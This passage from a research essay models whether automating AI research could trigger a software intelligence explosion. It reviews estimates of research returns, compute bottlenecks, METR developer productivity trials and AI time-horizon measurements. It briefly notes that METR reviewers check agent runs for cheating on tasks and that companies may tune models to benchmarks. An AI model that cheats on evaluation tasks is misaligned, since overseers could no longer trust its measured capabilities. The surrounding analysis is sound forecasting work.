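Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, and that staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. The ratio of these doublings is r = 1.33/1.24 = 1.07, slightly above the threshold.

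If the only question is whether r is above 1, duplicated effort needs no separate correction, because r compares results with all the effort that went in, wasted or not. The estimate would be too high only if AI researchers duplicated each other's work more than human researchers do, which is possible if they are all copies of one model.

Duplication matters more for speed, because the rate of acceleration depends on the difference λ − β, and past growth rates give only the ratio λ/β. Using averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, Chan and colleagues calculate that software progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck emerged. But a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is the opposite of what duplication would do. With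 λ = 0.6 and the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

Inputs other than labour are harder to deal with. While companies were hiring, they were also spending much more on experiment compute, which deserves some of the credit for new methods. One correction, also from Ho and Whitfill, weights the growth of each input by its share of research spending. About two-thirds of the spending goes on compute, which grows by 1.88 doublings a year, and the rest on staff, who grow by 1.23. Research inputs as a whole then grow by

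0.67 × 1.88 + 0.33 × 1.23 ≈ 1.67 doublings a year,

and r falls to 1.33/1.67, or about 0.8. A reasonable change to the denominator is therefore enough to turn a loop that compounds into one that fades. Tadepalli uses staff growth for his main estimate, because his model covers only research labour, and treats the broader measure as the upper end of his range.

### The estimates of 2025

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected ratios of this kind from several fields in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). All but the last come from Epoch AI.

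| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for algorithms in general is a very rough estimate. It comes from dividing the typical class of algorithm's efficiency gain on large problems, 28% per year, by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% per year. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this figure and give more weight to image recognition, where the range is 0.8 to 2.4.

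They then adjusted for what these ratios leave out. Most of the ratios measure only training efficiency, so they allowed up to a doubling of r for other improvements that multiply with it, such as fine-tuning and faster ways to run models. They allowed perhaps another doubling for new abilities that no efficiency measure captures. This gave an r of about 1 to 4. Finally, they lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, whereas the loop they were studying has fixed hardware.

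These adjustments are informed guesses, and each is large enough to decide the question. The final range runs from half to twice the threshold, so it hardly favours either side. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a companion simulation by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, used a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates, also from 2025, when they argue that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. The central estimates for three subfields are between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the most relevant of the three, the estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1.

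Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who published in each subfield. But ideas move between subfields. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique first developed for image recognition, and a count of language researchers misses the people who invented it. As Chan and colleagues point out, the resulting error could be in either direction. The true r is lower than 1.89 if effort in the neighbouring fields grew faster than effort on language, and higher if it grew more slowly.

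### Separate returns for efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's October 2026 calibration estimates two kinds of returns, because acceleration in his model requires AI both to become cheaper to run and to take over more kinds of research task. The efficiency returns are the 1.07 worked out above, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability returns measure how many times the limit that human-only tasks place on research doubles when research effort doubles. He estimates these at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

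Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly. He starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. He then assumes that long tasks become rarer in a regular way, so that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The calculation is

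(1.31 × 0.46 × 2.79) / (0.39 × 1.24) ≈ 3.5.

Here 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rarer, 0.46 is the share of the horizon's growth that comes from software, and 2.79 is the number of times the horizon doubles in a year. In the denominator, 0.39 is one minus the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and 1.24 is staff growth.

The result looks well above 1, but it depends heavily on the figure of 1.31, which Tadepalli fitted to only 15 tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours. A real research project can take months. If he fits the same curve to tasks of more than one hour, 1.31 becomes 0.52 and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. If more work on some tasks also can't make up for neglecting others, the returns fall to about 0.5.

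To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. His condition for self-sustaining acceleration, that both returns exceed 1, holds in 49% of them. Only capability improves fast enough in 37%, only efficiency does in 7%, and neither does in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

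The rate of efficiency progress matters most, partly because the central estimate, 2.5-fold a year, is so close to the threshold. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, efficiency also has to grow 2.4-fold a year to keep the rate of progress steady. The plausible range is also wide, from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Progress accelerates in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

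That ranking also depends on his ranges, and the one for research effort, 1.9-fold to about 3.2-fold growth a year, may be too narrow. He also cites growth of only about 23% a year in research and engineering staff across the whole sector. If companies build freely on each other's published work, the wider workforce is arguably the right input, and dividing by its growth gives an r of about 4.4. The choice of whose effort to count can therefore affect r as much as the measurement of efficiency does.

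### How fast efficiency has improved

The table compares five measurements of efficiency progress. The last column divides each by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth. The resulting values show how much the choice of measurement matters, but they are not proper estimates of r, because the measurements cover different periods and the staff figure mostly covers the years since late 2022.

| Measurement | Gain per year | Resulting r |
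|---|---|---|
| Training language models, only gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models at a fixed level of performance, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training models to a fixed level across many benchmarks | about 6-fold | 2.1 |

Tadepalli's 2.5-fold figure is a weighted average of the first four. Half the weight goes to the cost of running models, because this determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. The measurement of this cost uses the prices of models that anyone can download, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Raw prices fell much faster, 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. But some of that fall came from better chips, and some from using more training compute to make models cheaper to run.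 A developer with a fixed stock of chips could not keep relying on either.

The fastest rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Few benchmarks cover models from different years, because benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a single scale to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The next step, explained in Epoch AI's *Capabilities index*, uses data on training compute to separate gains due to more compute from gains due to better software. Chan and colleagues cite the result as a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, or about sixfold a year.

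Ho and colleagues describe their estimate as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. One likely reason it is higher is that benchmark scores reflect improvements made after a model's initial training, which older measures of text prediction don't capture. Some of the gain could also come from companies focusing on the skills that benchmarks test. Claude models, for instance, do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one involving images.

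The slowest rate comes from experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest models. They could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The rest came from changes whose benefits grow with training compute. The transformer, for example, helps large models much more than small ones.

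This does not mean that r is 0.1. A developer whose computing power stopped growing today would still have very large computers and would keep the full benefit of every method that works at that scale. The experiments show that much of the past gain in efficiency would not have happened if models had stayed small. They do not show how many new methods researchers would find if models stayed large but stopped growing.

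The newest evidence suggests that software has progressed quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Davidson and Houlden assumed in their simulation that only half of recent AI progress came from software.

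Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Work like that of Ho and colleagues relies on such estimates to distinguish the effect of better software from that of more compute. Overestimating compute by a constant factor would not distort the measured growth rate of software efficiency. But if the overestimate grew from nothing to threefold over two years, the true yearly growth factor would be about 1.7 times the measured one.

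However, fast software progress doesn't by itself show that returns are high. Tadepalli's method treats staff growth as the growth of research effort, which is reasonable only while AI contributes little. Suppose staff grow 2.4-fold in a year and AI also doubles each person's output. Research effort then grows nearly fivefold, and a sixfold gain in efficiency implies an r of about 1.2, not 2.1. The more AI helps with research, the more an estimate of r depends on measuring research uplift. Kaplan's account is good evidence that software has been improving quickly, but it can't show that the loop compounds without a matching measure of effort.

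### When only AI labour grows

Even a precise historical ratio might not apply to automated research. The most serious problem is that some past gains may have depended on growing compute, which would make the historical estimate of r too high for a developer with fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in scale may have opened up new easy improvements, which researchers then found. At a fixed scale, no new supply would open up.

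Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that methods that work better at larger scale count against an explosion but thinks the effect is small. His argument depends on how often companies measure progress. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Someone who compares old and new methods across that whole range credits software with a large gain that depended on growth in compute. But if the benefit rises smoothly and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, four months of growth raise the benefit by about 6%. A company that tests new methods every few months, at the scale it is then using, would make only a small error.

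This is a good reply for measurements inside companies, though Davidson is guessing how they make them and asks them to publish the data. It is weaker for the public estimates, several of which cover about a decade. It also doesn't answer the worry about fresh sets of easy improvements, because frequent testing would count those as software progress too. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, adds that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. But Eth and Davidson note that with better software each experiment needs less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. How much this helps depends on how far labour can replace experiment compute.

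Another problem is that automation could multiply research labour by a thousand or more in a short time. Economists have tested these growth equations on research that expands by a few percent a year, and AI companies have expanded their staff two- or threefold a year. Chan and colleagues point out that the equation gives absurd results for huge increases, since it implies that infinite labour would produce infinite progress at once. The historical ratio may still show whether a loop can compound over many months, but it is a poor guide to the first weeks after such an increase.

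Most published estimates of r also use the efficiency of training models, while the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of running them. This difference seems fairly minor. After the adjustment for hardware, the cost of running models has fallen 3.2-fold a year, about the same rate as the 2.7-fold fall in the cost of training them. The estimates of r may be too low, because they assume, as the basic model does, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one.

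The remaining objection is that ideas will get harder to find faster than before. A constant r already allows for them getting harder to find. Tadepalli gives examples of gains that researchers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Physical limits will eventually lower r anyway, so Eth and Davidson think an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon.

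But they argue that the limits are probably far away. Training the first systems able to automate AI research will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a person's brain performs as they grow up, so there should be much room for more efficient learning. They also estimate an r of about 7 over the history of computer hardware. That may be somewhat too high, but it suggests that high returns can last for decades. Still, knowing from the brain that much more efficient learning is possible doesn't show how to achieve it, and r could fall below 1 long before software came close to any physical limit.

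An r below 1 would still allow a large burst of progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which full automation has already cut software's doubling time to one month, and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together. The size of the initial jump in research labour may therefore matter more for a forecast of the first year than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

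## Whether software can advance without more computing power

Extra research labour speeds up software only if the new researchers can test their ideas, and tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments, meaning any training that did not directly shape a released model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with fewer chips, also use far more compute for experiments than for final runs, even though they can copy a good deal from richer rivals.

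AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. If the supply of chips is fixed, running more of these systems leaves fewer chips for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### How researchers test an idea

A researcher with a new training method usually compares it with the existing one on a small model, repeats the comparison at a few larger sizes and fits a curve to the results. The curve is used to estimate whether the advantage would hold in a model thousands of times larger. If the estimate is good, the developer tries the method in a large run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. AI can write the code faster and pick better ideas, but the run takes as much computation as before. If a developer's chips can handle 100 comparisons a week and its AI researchers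 propose 1,000, most will have to wait.

The wait is shorter if small experiments are enough. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the LSTM, an older design for language models, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. This growing advantage appeared in models with no more than 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Small tests can therefore reveal an idea that helps mainly at large scale, provided researchers look at how the gain changes with size.

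Extrapolation can also go wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small models to derive a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. The rule works well at the sizes they tested but allocates too little to data at larger ones, and a DeepMind team corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the old rule would have wasted nearly three-quarters of the compute in a large 2023 training run. Some of the causes were avoidable, such as leaving part of the model out of the parameter count, so more careful researchers might have found the right rule without larger runs. But even careful researchers would miss an idea that makes small models worse and large ones better, because it would fail when they first tested it on small models.

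Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute needed to develop each of 36 innovations used in training the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible with only eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. This is encouraging for software-only progress, but the number of innovations is a poor measure of their value. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Barnett also found that the requirements of the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year, and a developer with fixed hardware could not keep up with that growth for long.

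Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches 100. They add that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because those researchers expected to have more chips each year. If researchers expected no increase, they might find methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how productive the search for such methods would be.

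### Two opposite estimates

Tadepalli used the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily work on one research task replaces work on another. It can also describe how easily research labour replaces experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for labour and compute from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company responds by buying disproportionately more compute per employee, it can presumably substitute compute for researchers easily.

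Their basic equation is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/p),

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rise 10% relative to compute, a company with σ = 2 raises its compute per employee by about 20%.

The data consist of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on the cost of renting the chips each company probably used. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

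They estimated σ in two ways. The compute version treats all research compute as equally useful, whatever the size of the experiments. The frontier version assumes experiments must grow with the largest training runs, so it replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The table shows the values of σ and some of the checks they ran.

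| Data used | Compute version | Frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The compute version's σ of 2.58 means that labour replaces compute easily. The frontier version's σ of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the model doesn't allow negative values. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because a unit of computation became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which in the compute version means they were switching to the cheaper input, and in the frontier version means they were paying more for experiments that labour couldn't replace.

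Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the compute version is below the critical value of 1, while the main estimate is above it. The frontier version has a worse problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so its importance can't be estimated from the data. The ratio is also doubtful, since the estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its compute for experiments is for the same company and year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade could badly distort it.

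σ determines how high the returns to research (r) must be for software progress to accelerate without more compute. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of compute in research. Compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, and using that share as γ gives a threshold of 3, well above the estimated r of 1.89 for language models. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

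These thresholds assume that better software does not reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If it does, labour and the number of experiments on models of today's ability grow together, and the threshold for r returns to 1 whatever σ is. But if useful experiments must involve models nearly as good as the newest one, the efficiency gain goes into improving both the newest model and the experimental ones, and the number of experiments stays the same. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed because nobody knows whether experiments must keep pace with the newest models. Better extrapolation would help, but learning as much from runs a tenth the size is a one-time tenfold gain, and sustained acceleration would require the necessary experiments to keep shrinking.

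### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Whitfill and Wu combine labour L and compute K into research effort F. With equal weights on both,

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

In this example, labour and compute both start at 1, and labour then rises to 10 while compute stays fixed. If σ = 2, research effort rises to (½ + ½√10)², or about 4.3 times its old level. If σ = 0.5, it rises to 1/(½ + ½ × 0.1), or about 1.8 times, and the gap between the two cases widens as labour grows further.

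| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 270 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit |

The middle column is the pessimistic end of the range that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers most likely, which runs up to σ = 1. Economists' estimates for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy are mostly lower, roughly 0.45 to 0.87. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research. The economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed perhaps twofold, so they are a weak guide to a thousandfold change. They also count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, companies reorganise production around whatever input is abundant, and fast AI researchers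 might do the same in weeks.

Forethought also relies on a judgement that unlimited superhuman researchers would surely speed up software progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. That judgement fits σ = 0.83 only because the formula gives labour and compute equal weight. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling on the speed-up falls from 32-fold to about 8-fold. Forethought could restore the ceiling by moving σ closer to 1, but then the guess about the ceiling would determine σ, and the formula would add nothing. But the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were.

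A better argument is that software progress has not slowed even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips. This counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. It is weaker evidence about the leading developers, who have bought a large part of the supply and may have been able to run as many such experiments as ever. Forethought itself puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

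### Experiments on research budgets

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the 2025 estimates inconclusive, suggest that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

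Doubling labour is probably too small a change to settle the question. With equal weights, it raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ = 0.5 and 1.46-fold if σ = 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. A tenfold change would separate the two cases clearly. The version with AI labour therefore looks the most useful, since a company can give one team ten times as many agents as another without hiring anyone.

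Researchers have built some of the tools for such a trial. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that counts an AI agent's data generation, model training and evaluation against a budget, and stops its work when the budget runs out. Changing only the budget would show how much extra compute helps a given agent. To find out whether labour can replace compute, experimenters would also have to vary the number or ability of the agents.

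The results so far come mostly from agents that chose how much of their compute budget to use. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each trained a model with up to 1,000 GPU-hours, and those that used more did not produce better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000 each. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared runs that had the same agent and model, 312 runs in all, and found that those using more compute scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55. The results probably differ because skill varies so much between agents that it hides the effect of compute in *RSI Arena*. But even the correlation in the second paper may arise because agents keep searching, and so use more compute, when the search is already going well.

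Agents also waste much of their compute. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) found in *ComputeWise* that agents on simulated chips spent only 52% of GPU time on work needed for the answer, while the chips sat idle 26% of the time. Software that guided the agents cut the extra time they took to reach the answer by over 80%. This is strong evidence that a fixed stock of chips can do more useful work, but eliminating all the waste would raise useful compute only about 1.9-fold, and a developer can make that gain only once.

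Agents are sometimes limited by a lack of good ideas rather than a lack of chips. METR (2026) had agents speed up the training of a small language model and counted the cost of both their tokens and their experiments. The agents beat human researchers only up to a budget of about $3,000, and spending more brought little further improvement. They could have paid for more experiments but had run out of good ideas. Better models should ease that limit, and a shortage of chips might become visible only then. If compute is not a bottleneck today, that would therefore be weak evidence that it will not become one.

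### Training time, data and slow tests

Even with enough chips, a new model takes time to train. The largest runs can last three months or more, which allows only about four generations a year. One workaround is to keep improving the same model with further training or better surrounding software. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in a particular domain as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. This supports the approach, though mostly for one improvement at a time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far it can go.

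Another workaround is to shorten the runs. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain to use on a better model. Shortening runs also sets a developer back less when progress is fast. Cutting a run to a third of its length on the same chips offsets a threefold gain in efficiency. Making up that loss takes seven to fourteen months if efficiency grows 2.5-fold to sixfold a year, but would take three to six weeks at ten times that pace. The arithmetic is sound, but no developer has yet had to shorten its runs repeatedly while keeping each model better than the last.

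Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that new internet data will no longer keep up with AI developers' needs after 2028, even if progress gets no faster. People may also be unable to write useful examples for models that surpass them. Models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This works well in mathematics and coding and suits much of AI research, but it is mostly unproven where a program can't check the result. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish better filtering of existing text, which looks like a one-time gain, from creating new practice problems, which AI could help automate.

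Some fields can't avoid slow tests in the physical world. In biology, feedback may take months and be noisy or expensive, however many AI researchers are waiting for it. Faster AI research might discover methods that learn from far fewer examples, but nobody has made such a discovery, so this workaround has the weakest support. AI research rarely needs slow physical tests, so they need not stop software-only acceleration, but they could delay its spread to other fields.

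### How long software has to carry the acceleration

The phase has to last long enough to cover most of the remaining distance to transformative AI. If covering that distance would take five years at the old pace, it would take two and a half years at twice the pace, 20 months at three times and six months at ten times.

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress reaches ten times its earlier pace about 17 months after full automation. Software efficiency doubles nine times in that time, which would have taken about 40 months at the earlier pace. If the acceleration then stopped, software would be about two years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That is a large gain, but it would be enough to predict transformative AI only for someone who already expected it fairly soon. The calculation leaves out any immediate jump in pace when research is automated. Forethought, whose simulation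 includes one, gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of total AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten.

The claim that the speed-up comes first needs less time. A year might be enough if broad economic effects had not already begun, because explosive and fading growth took about that long to look clearly different in the earlier worked example.

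In practice, developers will keep adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, so software has to supply only the extra acceleration. If labour easily replaces compute, software could supply it within the periods above. But with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited AI labour at most doubles research effort. With the earlier allowance for duplicated work (λ = 0.6), that doubling makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast. Five years of software progress would take a little over three years at best, and by then the developer would have many times as many chips.

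## What controlled trials and task tests show

The feedback loop can start only if AI adds to the research that an AI company's staff already do. The cleanest way to measure this is to randomly assign when people may use AI, then compare how long their work takes. METR has done this with software developers, whose work overlaps with that of research engineers.

### Two trials with software developers

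*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, run in early 2025, when coding agents were new. Sixteen developers worked on 246 of their own tasks and could use AI on a random selection of them. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

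Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when it made them about 0.84 times as fast. The slowdown result is out of date because it concerns models several generations old. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured speed is less dated, and it is a reason for caution about staff surveys of uplift.

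One participant warned at the time, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results METR (2026) published in February, with uplift calculated from the change in time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
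|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same people | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new people | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

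One developer described avoiding submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose someone has three tasks like that and seven that take two hours either way. All ten take 74 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 3.7. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial finds no uplift. But 3.7 may overstate the value of AI, since the developer might never have attempted the three big tasks without it. Participants told METR that AI had changed which kinds of work they took on.

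*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* assigns deliberately generous values to the missing tasks and people, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. That makes an undetected doubling of speed in late 2025 look unlikely for the typical participant, though the result depends on guesses about work that nobody observed.

The design also becomes less reliable as AI improves. The more people gain from AI, the fewer will agree to a trial that might randomly assign them to work without it, so the trial loses the people and tasks with the largest gains. A forecaster tracking uplift through repeated trials of this kind would therefore get the least reliable results when uplift became large. METR's possible remedies include higher pay for short, intensive trials and random assignment of whole developers instead of tasks. Assigning whole developers would reduce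 the selection of tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. Another remedy is to give everyone the same fixed tasks, which is close to what METR already does when it tests AI on its own.

### How time horizons work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For other tasks, it relies on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. The curve can be written as

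p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is h / 4^(1/k). An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours if k is 1, but only 48 minutes if k is 0.6. METR (2026) found that failures on very easy tasks tend to make the fitted curve too shallow. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

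The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
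| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks Opus 4.6's was estimated at 12 hours. She doesn't take that figure literally, because the suite had few tasks that long. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and by May it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

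METR's current suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

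METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more than these errors do. When METR revised its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed.

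Equal multiples of human time also do not add equal difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. Extending an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 is thus much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, and part of the growth after GPT-4 came from passing through this easier range. Most of the fast growth of 2025 is still real, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range in February 2025, and by that November Opus 4.5 had a horizon more than five times as long, a doubling every 3.7 months.

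It is less clear that growth has become any faster since. In January METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, slightly shorter than the 3.6 months reported in November, but the two figures come from different tasks. Growth has not slowed much either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the doubling time would return to the older seven months in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly, but there was no sign of this by November.

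### From finished tasks to research uplift

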